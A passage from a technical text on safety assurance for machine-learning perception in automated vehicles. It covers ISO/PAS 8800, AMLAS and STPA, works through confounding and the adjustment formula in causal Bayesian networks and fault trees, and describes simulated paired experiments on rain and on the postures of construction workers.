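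The empty cells under "wrong classification" mean that no measure addresses this error during operation, so temperature scaling has to be good enough before release. Temperature scaling adjusts the network's scores after training so that, for example, about 80% of the detections it reports with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. An error in this adjustment could also undermine any run-time check that relies on the model's confidence, because the check would use the wrong values.

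These entries affect how developers should tune the detector. Burton observes that some errors, such as false negatives, may have no effective countermeasure during operation, while filters may remove most false positives. Developers could then let the network raise more false alarms so that it misses fewer people, even if its overall benchmark score falls. They would first need to measure how well the filter works, because one that removes random, momentary false detections may not remove those caused by a poster that looks like a person in every frame.

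### From a paper to a specification

Burton ended his paper by proposing that the standards then in preparation refer to a causal model of safety. One of them was ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. It contains a causal model of where functional insufficiencies come from, with sections on the cause-and-effect chain and on classes of root causes. The model is used to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. ISO does not prescribe these in detail because it considers the applications too varied and the technology too fast-moving. It concentrates instead on principles for building an argument for each project.

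*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British Standards Institution (BSI), works through an example component that recognises traffic signs and lists the relevant requirements of the specification. One requires developers to trace each refined safety requirement either to the safety requirements, assumptions or critical scenarios they started from, or to the possible influencing factors or root causes of insufficiencies and triggering conditions. Developers therefore need not trace every requirement to a root cause. The rules for data are stricter, because developers must analyse possible insufficiencies in their data sets together with the root causes.

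Hawkins begins with a vehicle-level analysis that sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers derive a requirement for the component from this limit, the number of signs the car will pass, the number of frames the decision software needs and the braking distance. The component must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections and position errors.

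The developers then translate all three requirements into one they can measure during training, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines misses, false alarms and the accuracy of the boxes. Very accurate boxes could therefore offset too many misses, so the developers have to justify their claim that 0.90 satisfies all three. A second machine-learning requirement is to achieve the same score under varying rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

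These six features are hypotheses about what causes errors. The developers choose them by studying the operating environment and the known weaknesses of the machine-learning method, and the choice determines which data they collect. They must obtain images for every viable combination of the features. Each feature has three or four levels, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations for each of the 43 classes of sign in the example, or 74,304 in total. The whole collection has about 52,000 images. Some combinations cannot occur on a real road, but many that can occur will have no image.

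When the developers check their data, they find too few images with heavy rain. They fill the gap with artificial images, for which they use generative AI to add rain and glare and simple mathematical models to add fog, and inspect a random sample to see whether the results are realistic. (The original pictures come from Germany, so they also remove signs that British roads do not have.)

People who did not develop the model then verify it on separate data, which include extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find hard. Because fog is especially difficult for the car's sensors, they increase artificial haze step by step and record the level at which the score falls below 0.90. The selected model's score stays at or above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

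A reader can trace one suspected cause through these documents. A shortage of heavy rain in the data might cause missed detections in heavy rain, a data requirement exposes the shortage, and artificial images reduce it. However, the published curve is for haze, so it does not show whether the artificial rain improved detection in real rain. Even for fog, someone still has to establish how a haze level of 0.5 compares with fog on a real road.

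### Arguments and control loops

The same stop signs appear in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Their method, AMLAS, comes from the University of York and divides the work into six stages: scope of the safety claims, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In each stage, developers fill in a template for part of the safety case. The data template, for example, divides the claim that the data are sufficient into claims about relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, each with its own evidence.

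Developers using AMLAS give each piece of evidence a place in the argument and record what it depends on. The method does not identify causes by itself. One stated assumption is that the system-level safety analysis assigned the right requirements to the component. If the car later gets a different camera, an engineer can look up which claims relied on the old one, even if the developers were wrong about why the detector makes errors.

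System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, looks for causes that examining single components could miss. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that the method treats accidents as the result of inadequate control rather than as chains of component failures. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) emphasises that the components may all be working correctly. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian only after finding her in three successive frames, while the planning software assumes that every report is immediate. The car brakes late even though both components behave as their designers intended.

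An STPA team first decides which losses it wants to prevent. It draws the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback, then looks for situations in which, for example, a late or missing command would be dangerous. Finally, it asks why the controller might behave that way.

*Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, by Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues, uses the example of a vehicle that drives over a snow-covered kerb at a bus stop and injures someone waiting there. ISO 21448 separates the triggering condition (the snow) from the insufficiency (a design that cannot handle covered kerbs), while STPA groups both under "causal factors". Ahlbrecht and colleagues also point out that STPA gives no systematic way to specify the operating conditions, and they cite criticism that it needs more detail to cover causes within perception. STPA is therefore less useful for analysing causes inside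 the trained network than causes around it.

The best evidence for the method concerns the reliability of an online service, not the errors of a neural network. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that two Google engineers, working part-time on an STPA pilot for five months, found defects in the service. Finding them in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is an impressive return on the effort, but that judgement was made with hindsight.

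ISO/PAS 8800 includes a worked STPA example in an annex, and *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists STPA among the suitable methods for the safety analysis that the specification requires. Its own example is a driver-assistance function that lets people take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, but its perception software places it on the motorway. The car therefore offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

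Because the driver remains responsible, the conventional analysis of malfunctions had placed this function in the lowest class, which carries no special safety requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues still find a hazard. Using a cause tree, a diagram that branches from the hazard down to possible causes, they trace it to a problem in what the network learned. They then derive requirements, such as that the car must calculate, at least five times a second, a confidence value for being on a permitted road, and must alert the driver and slow down if the value falls below 0.80. They present this as a proof of concept, and suggest raising the threshold, for example to 0.85, if tests show too much risk.

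### A plausible chain is still a guess

All these methods depend on people who know the system well and can imagine how it might go wrong. Burton says engineers will have to identify causal links through "qualitative engineering judgements" as well as statistical correlations between properties of the inputs, the models and the safety evidence. His pedestrian table illustrates such judgements, but he does not test its links on a trained detector.

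Some entries in the table are so broad that almost any miss would fit them. The table attributes both wrong classifications and some false negatives to underspecification and a lack of scalable oversight. Roughly, this means that nobody stated precisely enough what the network should learn, and that people can check only a small part of what it does. The remedy listed for both is a balanced training set. This may well be right, but it would fit the umbrella, the half-hidden child and the scooter equally well, so it does little to help engineers decide which images to collect.

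The metric beside that remedy is the coverage of a model of the operating conditions, meaning how many of the listed conditions the data include. This shows whether the developers applied the remedy, but not whether it worked. A detector can train on images from every listed condition and still miss people in several of them. Burton recognises the general problem, since he requires an argument that the properties engineers measure correlate with the safety-relevant failures that remain.

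An analysis can also miss causes that nobody thought to list, which Gansch and Adee call ontological uncertainty. Hawkins's list of six features, which he describes as simplified, does not include snow. Any reviewer from a cold country would notice that, but other gaps may be harder to spot. The number of rows in an analysis reflects the team's effort but is of little use for judging how many rows are missing.

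The analysis is useful despite these limits. It costs far less than driving millions of kilometres, and it can begin before the car has driven at all. It also gives testers specific things to look for. An engineer who suspects that umbrellas cause errors will photograph many of them, whereas a random sample might include only a handful.

### When a remedy works

Defenders of engineering analysis can answer that it tests its guesses. In Burton's scheme, engineers begin each round with the acceptance criteria, gather evidence, choose remedies and measure again. Paterson and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which the conditions that cause a model to fail verification lead to new robustness requirements and then to more data. If a suspected cause is wrong, its remedy will probably achieve little, and the next measurements will show that.

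Even a disappointing result is informative. If the developers add 5,000 good images of people under umbrellas to the training data and the detector still misses just as many such people, a shortage of those images was probably not the main problem. Before drawing that conclusion, the developers should check that the new images resemble real ones, especially if they are artificial.

It is harder to learn from a success. Suppose that the miss rate for people under umbrellas falls from 15% to 9% after retraining. The developers may conclude that they have confirmed the cause, but several other explanations remain:

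- The new images came from wet evenings, and the detector learned to cope better with darkness.
- Any 5,000 additional pictures of pedestrians would have helped as much.
- Training involves chance, so a second run on the old data might also have produced a better network.
- The developers picked umbrellas because that group had the worst score of fifty. Part of the bad score was then probably bad luck, and a fresh test would have looked better without any retraining.

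More data can compensate for a weakness that came from the network's architecture or from the labels, so an improvement after adding data does not show that a lack of data caused the weakness. Similarly, aspirin often relieves a headache that was not caused by a lack of aspirin.

If the test was sound, the new rate on the tested streets is 9%, regardless of what lowered it. The explanation matters when the safety case uses it to support a claim about another place. A manufacturer that believes it has solved the umbrella problem might expand to a sunny city where people carry parasols. If the detector has only improved in the dark, it may still miss those people in daylight.

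Burton's cycle may not expose this mistake, because it ends when the argument is convincing enough, and a wrong explanation can be convincing when the results have improved. The developers can first check the results they already have. If the miss rate for people without umbrellas after dark also fell by two fifths, from 10% to 6%, the darkness of the added images may well explain the improvement. For a more decisive check, they can return to the old data, add 5,000 dark images without umbrellas instead, and retrain several times. If the detector then misses just as few people under umbrellas, the developers were wrong to attribute the improvement to the umbrellas in the added images.

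## Observational data: when correlation gives the wrong remedy

Retraining a network several times to check one explanation is expensive. Most developers also have cheaper evidence in thousands of hours of recordings, in which light, weather and traffic varied naturally. These recordings show which conditions go together with misses. But to choose a remedy, an engineer needs to know how changing one of those conditions would affect the misses, which can be quite different.

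### Brighter pictures, more misses

Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, give an example in which the two point in opposite directions. A camera-based detector's misses depend on the weather and on luminance, the light intensity of the object in view. The probabilities are invented, but there are few enough of them to check by hand:

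| Weather | Share of objects | Low, medium, high luminance | Missed at low | Missed at medium | Missed at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 60% | 5%, 40%, 55% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Rain | 30% | 20%, 60%, 20% | 7.5% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Snow | 10% | 60%, 30%, 10% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 10.5% |

In sunshine the detector misses 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.035 + 0.55 × 0.04 = 3.8% of objects. The same calculation gives 7.3% in rain and 10.35% in snow, so the overall miss rate is

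0.6 × 0.038 + 0.3 × 0.073 + 0.1 × 0.1035 ≈ 0.055, or 5.5%

Now suppose an engineer picks out the objects with high luminance. These are 40% of the total, made up of 33% in sunshine, 6% in rain and 1% in snow. Their miss rate is

(0.33 × 0.04 + 0.06 × 0.08 + 0.01 × 0.105) / 0.40 ≈ 0.0476, or 4.76%

This is better than average, and much better than the 8.2% for low-luminance objects. The engineer might well conclude that the car should brighten its pictures before passing them to the detector.

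But if every object had high luminance and the weather stayed as it was, the miss rate would be

0.6 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.105 = 0.0585, or 5.85%

This is worse than the original 5.5%. The same two calculations for each level of luminance give:

| Luminance | Miss rate among objects that have it | Miss rate if every object had it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
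| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

The middle column suggests that brighter is always better, but in the right-hand column medium luminance is best and high luminance is worst.

The columns differ because of the weather. Sunshine makes objects bright and also makes them easier to detect for reasons unrelated to brightness. Objects in sunshine make up 82.5% of the bright objects but 60% of all objects, so the low miss rate for bright objects mostly reflects good weather. Weather is a confounder, a common cause of two quantities that makes their association differ from the effect of one on the other. Within each kind of weather, the detector misses more objects at high luminance than at medium.

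### The adjustment formula

Both calculations average the miss rates for bright objects over the three kinds of weather, but with different weights. Writing L for luminance and w for the weather, the rate among bright objects is

P(miss | L = high) = sum over w of P(miss | L = high, w) × P(w | L = high)

and the rate if every object were bright is

P(miss | do(L = high)) = sum over w of P(miss | L = high, w) × P(w)

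The second equation is the adjustment formula. It follows from the order in which the example's quantities arise. Weather comes first, luminance depends on weather, and a miss depends on both, so the probability of any combination is

P(w) × P(L | w) × P(miss | L, w)

Setting luminance to high removes the influence of weather on luminance. The middle factor therefore becomes 1 for high luminance and 0 for the other levels, while the outer factors stay the same. Summing over the three kinds of weather then gives the formula. An engineer can estimate every quantity on its right-hand side from recordings, without changing the light on a real street.

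Gansch and colleagues use the example to compare two ways of processing the images. An engineer who trusted the association would brighten them. If that turned half of the medium images into bright ones and a tenth of the dark images into medium ones, the miss rate would rise from 5.5% to 5.66%, or about 16 more misses per 10,000 objects. An engineer who used the adjusted figures would aim for medium brightness. If that meant darkening 40% of the bright images and brightening a tenth of the dark ones, the miss rate would fall from 5.5% to 5.39%, or about 11 fewer misses per 10,000 objects.

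These results assume that changing an image's brightness in software affects the detector in the same way as a change in the light. That may not hold, because brightening a dark image also amplifies its noise, and darkening an overexposed one does not restore lost detail. The graph has one table of miss rates for both kinds of brightness, so the recordings cannot show whether the assumption is right.

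The 4.76% figure is still correct, and it is the right one for some decisions. If a manufacturer allowed the car to drive only when luminance was high, the detector would miss 4.76% of the objects it encountered, because the car would mostly be driving in sunshine. Restricting the operational design domain selects conditions without changing them, so the ordinary conditional probability applies as long as the remaining conditions stay as they were. Brightening the pictures changes luminance but not the weather, so the adjusted figure applies.

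Adjustment also needs more data than a plain average. Only one object in a hundred in the example is both bright and in snow, but the adjusted rate gives such objects a weight of 10%. A test with 5,000 objects would include about 50 of them. If the detector missed 5, the 95% Wilson interval for their miss rate would run from about 4% to 21%. That uncertainty alone could move the adjusted rate by more than the difference between 4.76% and 5.85%.

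### Building the network

The example is a small causal Bayesian network. It has a causal graph, whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects without forming a cycle, and a table for each quantity that lists its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. An ordinary Bayesian network has the same form, but its arrows need not represent causes, because the same probabilities can be factored in any order. An ordinary network can predict misses from luminance, but it gives no basis for predicting what changing the luminance would do.

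To build a causal network, engineers first choose the variables and the values each can take. Weather might be sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy. Engineers usually have to divide a continuous variable such as luminance into a few levels, because estimating a full distribution takes a lot of data and computation. When the levels are coarse, two objects with "medium" luminance may still differ in ways that affect the detector.

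The engineers then draw the arrows. Koopmann and colleagues point out that an arrow means only that a direct influence is possible, so leaving one out is the stronger assumption. Omitting the arrow from traffic density to luminance, for instance, assumes that dense traffic doesn't directly change the light. A dashed double-headed arrow shows that two quantities may share unlisted causes. Koopmann and colleagues also give a test of whether the graph is detailed enough: once the direct causes of a quantity are known, it should be statistically independent of everything except its effects. If misses still vary with the time of day among objects with the same weather and luminance, the graph is missing something, perhaps street lighting.

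Gansch and colleagues prefer to take the arrows from experts and the probabilities from data. Experts can usually explain why snow makes objects harder to see, but they are unreliable judges of whether it raises the miss rate by three percentage points or six. Leaving out arrows also reduces the data needed. A network in the same paper, for a car with two sensors, has seven quantities and 432 possible combinations of their values. Engineers would have to estimate 431 separate probabilities without any assumptions, but only 42 with the network's arrows.

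Building the graph before collecting the data can help engineers decide what to record. In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025) propose deriving requirements for data and models from causal models of existing domain knowledge. They demonstrate the workflow on an industrial fault-detection system and call their work a vision paper. In the luminance example, a team that never recorded the weather could not have calculated the 5.85%.

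Finally, the engineers query the network. With one confounder, the adjustment formula is enough. For more complicated graphs, Pearl's do-calculus provides rules for rewriting a question about an intervention using only observable probabilities. If such an expression exists, the effect is "identifiable" from the recordings. Adjusting for every recorded quantity can give a wrong estimate. For example, low luminance makes the camera expose for longer, which blurs moving people. Comparing only pictures with equal exposure times would hide that part of the effect of luminance.

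Separate tables also make the results easier to reuse when something changes. If the manufacturer moves to a rainier city, the engineers can replace the weather table and reweight the miss rates. This is similar to how Herd and colleagues keep separate records for each situation, and the same caveat applies, since the rain itself may be heavier in the new city. If a supplier retrains the detector, the engineers have to measure the miss rates again but can keep the weather and luminance tables.

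The graph connects snow with missed detections but leaves out the training images, the labels and the network's architecture, so it doesn't show where the detector's weakness came from. An engineer who learns from it that snow causes the detector to miss a tenth of the objects in snowy scenes still has to find out whether the detector needs more snowy training images or the camera needs a heated lens.

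### Two sensors and a fault tree

Engineers traditionally trace a failure to its causes with a fault tree, which starts from the failure at the top and branches down to basic events through AND and OR gates. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, whereas one is enough for an OR gate. Engineers calculate the probability of the top event from those of the basic events, usually assuming that the basic events are independent.

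Gansch and colleagues compare a fault tree and a causal Bayesian network for a car with two sensors, again with invented figures. The first sensor has trouble with small objects and partly hidden (occluded) ones, and the second with dense traffic and distant objects. The software that combines them misses 95% of the objects that both sensors miss, but one in 10,000 of those that only one sensor misses. Its overall miss rate is about 19 in 100,000.

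In the fault tree, the four conditions are independent. The network includes two more arrows, because dense traffic hides more objects and small objects are easier to hide. A small object is largely hidden in 27% of cases in dense traffic and 5% in light traffic. The network's gates are also imperfect, so a condition can raise the chance of a miss without guaranteeing one.

To rank the conditions, Gansch and colleagues define measures based on interventions. The relative causal effect compares a troublesome value x with a reference value that represents normal conditions:

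RCE = P(miss | do(X = x)) / P(miss | do(X = reference))

The interventional risk reduction worth compares the present miss rate with the rate if X always had its reference value:

IRRW = P(miss) / P(miss | do(X = reference))

An IRRW of 2 means that keeping X at its reference value would halve the misses. The conventional risk reduction worth (RRW) has the same form, but it uses cases in which X happened to have its reference value instead of an intervention that sets X to that value.

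| Condition | Troublesome value | Reference value | RCE | RRW | IRRW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | High | Low | 9.64 | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| Object distance | Far | Close | 5.36 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Occlusion | Largely hidden | Not hidden | 3.95 | 2.49 | 1.97 |
| Object size | Small | Normal | 2.66 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

The association exaggerates the benefit of removing occlusion. The system misses about 7.5 in 100,000 unoccluded objects, compared with 18.6 overall, which gives the RRW of 2.49. But unoccluded objects are also less likely to be small (15% against 20%) or in dense traffic (34% against 40%). If every object were in full view but its size and the traffic were unchanged, the system would still miss about 9.4 in 100,000. The other three conditions have no causes in the graph, so their RRW and IRRW are equal.

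RCE and IRRW can lead to different priorities. RCE doesn't depend on how often the troublesome value occurs, so a rare condition may have a large RCE but contribute few misses. Gansch and colleagues still consider RCE useful in a safety argument for identifying systematic weaknesses. Object size shows how much the choice of reference value matters. Small objects are much harder to detect than normal ones, but the IRRW for making every object normal in size is only 1.14, because this would remove the large objects, which are the easiest to detect, along with the small ones.

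In the fault tree, by contrast, the RRW for both dense traffic and distance is infinite, because the system in the tree cannot miss an object unless both are present. The network's figures are 3.59 and 2.31 when each condition is reduced to two values, as in the tree. Occlusion ranks third of the four conditions in the tree but first in the network by Birnbaum importance, a conventional measure of how quickly the probability of the top event rises with the probability of a basic event.

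That first place needs careful interpretation because Gansch and colleagues calculate Birnbaum importance in the network from observations, without an intervention. They attribute most of the change to confounding by traffic density. Signs of occlusion are partly signs of dense traffic, which also impairs the second sensor. A causal network can therefore mislead engineers just as a plain correlation can if they use the effect of observing an event to predict the effect of changing it. When the basic events in a fault tree really are independent, observing an event and bringing it about give the same figure, so the conventional measures have a causal meaning.

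### Which route the effect takes

Dense traffic can affect the combined output by hiding objects from the first sensor and by impairing the second sensor directly. Developers who want to make the car safer in dense traffic would like to know which effect matters more.

To separate the two routes, Gansch and colleagues give traffic density a different value on each. They let occlusion respond as if traffic were dense and the second sensor respond as if it were light, then swap the values. The calculation is counterfactual because no real street could have both densities at once. Whether it can be estimated from recordings depends on the causal graph. Here it can, because the two routes start with different arrows from traffic density and the graph has no hidden common causes.

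Dense traffic multiplies the miss rate by 1.19 through occlusion alone, which accounts for 2% of the total increase, and by 8.13 through the second sensor alone, which accounts for 82%. The remaining 16% occurs only when both routes operate together, since the system rarely misses an object unless both sensors do. Better handling of hidden objects would therefore do little to reduce the extra danger from dense traffic, even though occlusion had an IRRW of nearly 2 in the earlier comparison.

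Gansch and colleagues also change two conditions at a time. A largely hidden object in dense traffic is 32.1 times as likely to be missed as one in full view in light traffic. A small, largely hidden object is only 9.72 times as likely to be missed as one of normal size in full view, because both conditions affect the first sensor and the second can often compensate. They conclude that the software combining the sensors is the most critical part, and that developers should also prepare the detection algorithms for dense traffic combined with hidden or small objects.

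### When the road is slippery

Koopmann and colleagues apply the same theory to the traffic around the car, in work first circulated in 2022 and published in a journal in 2025. Their main example is low friction between tyres and road, defined as a coefficient of at most 0.4. They measure danger by calculating roughly how much of the available braking, and how much of the available steering, the car needs to avoid a collision, and taking the larger of the two numbers.

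They organise the investigation around four questions. For low friction, these are:

- Do the suspected causes, such as the weather, the temperature and the tyres, account for the low friction in the data?
- How strongly does low friction affect the measured danger?
- Does low friction account for enough of the increase in danger?
- How far would a proposed safety rule reduce the danger?

Koopmann and colleagues use the questions about what accounts for what to check the model. They compare the answers with thresholds before relying on the graph, and they propose several numerical indicators of its quality, which they evaluate on a small example. A failed check can reveal a missing cause. If the recordings contain many slippery roads on warm, dry days, the analysts have probably overlooked a cause such as gravel or spilled diesel. If the effect of low friction is small, perhaps because something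 else produced the association, they stop there. Otherwise they look for strong causes they can control. This leads them to the rule against driving in heavy precipitation when the temperature is at or below freezing.

Koopmann and colleagues treat that rule as an intervention on precipitation and temperature. Strictly, it selects when the car drives, as in the example of driving only in bright light. The excluded hours are probably also darker than average, which would make the remaining hours brighter. Comparing the remaining hours with all hours correctly includes the benefit of that extra light, while a calculation that only sets the temperature above freezing omits it.

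People slow down on ice, so the effect of low friction measured from recordings of human drivers includes their caution. An automated car that doesn't slow down could be in more danger than the recordings suggest. Engineers can allow for this only if the graph has a separate arrow from friction to speed and they replace the drivers' behaviour with the car's.

### Confidence while driving

A network can also provide a running estimate of how far to trust the detector. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, build one for automated valet parking, where the driver leaves the car at the entrance and it parks itself. They start from a hazard, a collision with a pedestrian hidden by an object, and use a fault tree to trace it back to conditions such as fog, rain and poor light. Each event in the tree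 becomes a variable in the network, and the gates become probability tables. They then add estimates of how completely the data cover the relevant scenarios and of the uncertainty in the detector's output.

While driving, the car enters the current conditions into the network and receives an updated confidence value. Despite the word "causal" in the title, this step is ordinary conditioning on observations, which is appropriate because the car observes the rain and doesn't cause it. The car faces a causal question when it has to decide how to respond to a low value, for example whether slowing down or switching on brighter lights would help.

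Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refine the limits of the operational design domain with rules that a learning algorithm extracts from simulated drives. Under one rule, when the sun is low and visibility is under about 4.8 kilometres, the car stays within its domain if the vehicle lighting is at most 60 lux and leaves it if the lighting is stronger. This may reflect a real effect, since headlights can dazzle a camera in fog, or it may come from something else that happened in the brightly lit simulations. Either way, the rule could work as a warning if the simulations resemble the car park. But dimming the headlights would help only if the light itself caused the problem.

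A proof-of-concept program called Open-DSC implements the method. Experts supply most of the initial probabilities, which simulation or operation can later refine. The method's value depends on whether the detector makes fewer errors when its confidence is high, which a developer would have to measure on real drives.

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) has a broader aim. Its models describe the conditions, both in the environment and inside the system, under which the system can operate safely. They combine causal dependencies with probabilities and logical constraints in a form that software can check. Engineers could use one model to analyse hazards, derive requirements and revise safety limits when the context changes.

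A world model is an AI system's internal representation of its surroundings, which it uses to predict how they will change. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains that such a model may learn that poor visibility is associated with collisions, but engineers making a safety case need to know how safety changes if visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades. Zou adds that requirements, simulations, run-time monitors and safety cases often contain different interpretations of uncertainty and acceptable risk. This could cause problems if, for example, the requirements define heavy rain by millimetres per hour while the monitor infers it from wiper speed.

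Zou and colleagues illustrate their method with driving examples in which they analyse hazards and derive safety requirements. They also offer it as a basis for verifying probabilistic guarantees and monitoring a car in operation. Evidence for these more ambitious uses would have to include error counts from a working system.

### How much the recordings can settle

Gansch and colleagues state that the figures for their perception system do not come from a real implementation, and they name validation with real data, possibly after simulation, as the next step. The luminance example shows that an association can lead to a harmful remedy, but not how often this happens in practice or whether the difference is usually large enough to matter. Even with the invented figures, the choice between the two remedies changes the result by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

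The calculations in the 2025 paper by Gansch and colleagues don't support Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti's description of the approach as mainly correlational. The comparison of remedies, the RCE and the IRRW all rely on interventions, and the calculation that separates the two routes leading from traffic density is counterfactual. The description would fit the conventional importance measures, which the paper includes for comparison. The approach is meant to estimate its probabilities from observations, not experiments, but its conclusions then depend on the causal graph as well.

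The main weakness of the adjustment formula is that it can remove the influence only of variables that somebody recorded, such as the weather. Suppose that objects are brighter on open roads, where no buildings shade them, and that pedestrians there are also further from the car. In every kind of weather, the share of pedestrians who are distant might then be 5 percentage points higher in bright images than in medium ones. If the detector's miss rate is 15 percentage points higher for distant pedestrians than for near ones, this alone produces a difference of 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points, which is the entire gap between the 5.85% for high luminance and the 5.10% for medium. Darkening the images would then not reduce the number of missed pedestrians, and a larger set of recordings would give the same wrong answer more precisely unless it included distance.

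Engineers can do this kind of calculation for their own results. They have reason to trust a conclusion that only an implausibly strong hidden confounder could reverse. In this case, a small difference in distance would be enough to reverse the conclusion, so they should record distance before they change the software.

Another problem is that data alone often cannot determine which way the arrows point. Gansch and colleagues begin with only two quantities, luminance and misses. Each helps to predict the other, and the data fit an arrow in either direction equally well. Only an intervention reveals the direction, because changing the light changes the miss rate, but altering the detector's output doesn't change how bright the street is. Sometimes causation runs both ways. Hard braking tilts the camera and may cause a miss, and a miss can lead to hard braking. Koopmann and colleagues note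 that grouping detailed events into broad quantities can create such cycles, which a causal graph doesn't allow. The engineers then have to split the quantities by time, so that a miss now affects braking a moment later.

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the arrows in a graph from statistical independence, and Gansch and colleagues suggest using them to find or check parts of a graph. They would not identify the right graph in the luminance example. Weather, luminance and misses all depend on one another directly, so there is no independence to use, and all six ways of drawing the arrows without a cycle fit the recordings equally well. In one of the six, luminance influences the weather, and both influence the misses. Weather is then no longer a confounder, the predicted miss rate for uniformly high luminance is 4.76% instead of 5.85%, and brightening the pictures again seems like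 a good remedy. Engineers can reject that graph only because they already know that a pedestrian's luminance doesn't affect the weather.

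## Controlled experiments: changing one thing at a time

Engineers who suspect that lighting affects a pedestrian detector can render the same street twice in a simulator, once dim and once bright. Every pedestrian stands at the same distance from the camera in both pictures, so distance cannot explain a difference in the detector's output, even if nobody thought of recording it. Ruling out unrecorded causes in this way is the main advantage of an experiment over driving recordings. The engineers set the suspected cause themselves and leave everything else alone, as do(X = x) requires.

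Changing the input image shows which conditions make a trained network miss people. Changing the training data shows how the network acquired that weakness, and changing the signals inside the network shows how the weakness leads to a wrong output.

### The same street, wet and dry

Suppose engineers build 1,000 street scenes, each with one pedestrian, and render every scene once in dry weather and once in rain. They run the detector on all 2,000 images and sort the pedestrians by the two results:

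| | Found in rain | Missed in rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the dry | 890 | 40 | 930 |
| Missed in the dry | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Rain raises the miss rate from 7% to 10%. This increase of 3 percentage points comes entirely from the 50 pedestrians whose results differ between the two versions. Of these, 40 were missed only with rain and 10 only without it, which gives (40 − 10) / 1,000. If rain made no difference, each of the 50 would be equally likely to be missed with rain or without it, and 40 or more would be missed only with rain in about one in 80,000 such experiments.

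Using the same scenes twice makes the estimate more precise. The 95% interval for the effect runs from about 1.6 to 4.4 points. With 1,000 dry scenes and 1,000 different wet ones, the same miss rates would give an interval from 0.6 to 5.4, because one set might happen to contain harder scenes. The engineers would then need about three times as many scenes to get an interval as narrow as the first.

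The pairs also show which pedestrians the detector missed because of the rain. Of the 100 people it missed in rain, it missed 60 in the dry as well, so rain made the difference for only 40. This comparison is possible because a simulator can rerun the same evening without the rain, which nobody can do with a real one.

The wet road may have reflected headlights onto the ten people whom the detector found only in rain. Alternatively, the detector's confidence may have been so close to its threshold that any small change to the picture would have pushed it over. The engineers could render those scenes again with the raindrops in different places. Reflections would probably help in every version, whereas borderline detections would appear in only some.

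The 3 points don't include the effect of umbrellas, because the simulated pedestrians keep them closed in both versions. To include it, the engineers would have to render open umbrellas in the rainy scenes.

### Kneeling workers

Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, report a controlled experiment on posture. They work for Gritt Robotics, whose robots move among crews on solar construction sites, where people often kneel or bend. They rendered 200 construction scenes in three versions, keeping the cameras, the lighting and the positions of the people fixed. The first version used the simulator's original digital people, the second used four new digital people standing upright, and the third put the new people in poses taken from real images. The detector was a YOLO11 model they had trained further on 200 public images of construction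 sites.

The detector found 54.6% of the new people when they stood and about 17 percentage points fewer when they took up the other poses. However, a crouching person also takes up less height in the picture, and small objects are harder to detect. Agarwal and colleagues therefore rendered two more versions, one with the standing figures shrunk and one with the posed figures enlarged, so that the heights matched. They made this comparison on 130 people who barely overlapped with anyone else:

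| Posed figures compared with standing figures | Change in recall (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both at normal size | −29.2 | −38.1 to −20.8 |
| Standing figures shrunk to match | −17.7 | −25.6 to −10.2 |
| Posed figures enlarged to match | −24.6 | −33.3 to −16.4 |

Height accounts for some of the difference but not most of it. The rest could come from the unfamiliar outline of a kneeling body or from the limbs and objects that hide parts of it. The experiment does not separate these effects, because a new pose changes both, but it does support the claim that these poses cause misses in the simulated scenes.

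Replacing the original digital people with the new ones, all of them standing, raised recall by about 17 points, so an incidental choice in building the scenes mattered as much as posture. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used the same digital people throughout the later comparisons. But the effect of posture might have been larger or smaller with different figures, and the simulated miss rates are a poor guide to the rates on a real site. The detector had found 87.5% of the people in the real photographs used to set its confidence threshold.

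A second detector, OWLv2, with no extra training on construction images, lost 14.7 points of recall when the pose changed and 10.0 points when the heights matched. The effect is therefore less likely to be specific to one network, although OWLv2's intervals for the 130 people included zero.

The cause of the weakness is still unknown. Agarwal and colleagues found that their own software for preparing training data probably discards images of kneeling and bending people more often than others, because it rejects images in which it cannot reliably locate a person's joints. This cannot explain the misses in the experiment, because that detector was trained on other data, but it could well weaken a future detector trained on the software's output.

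### Fog, darkness and an ambulance

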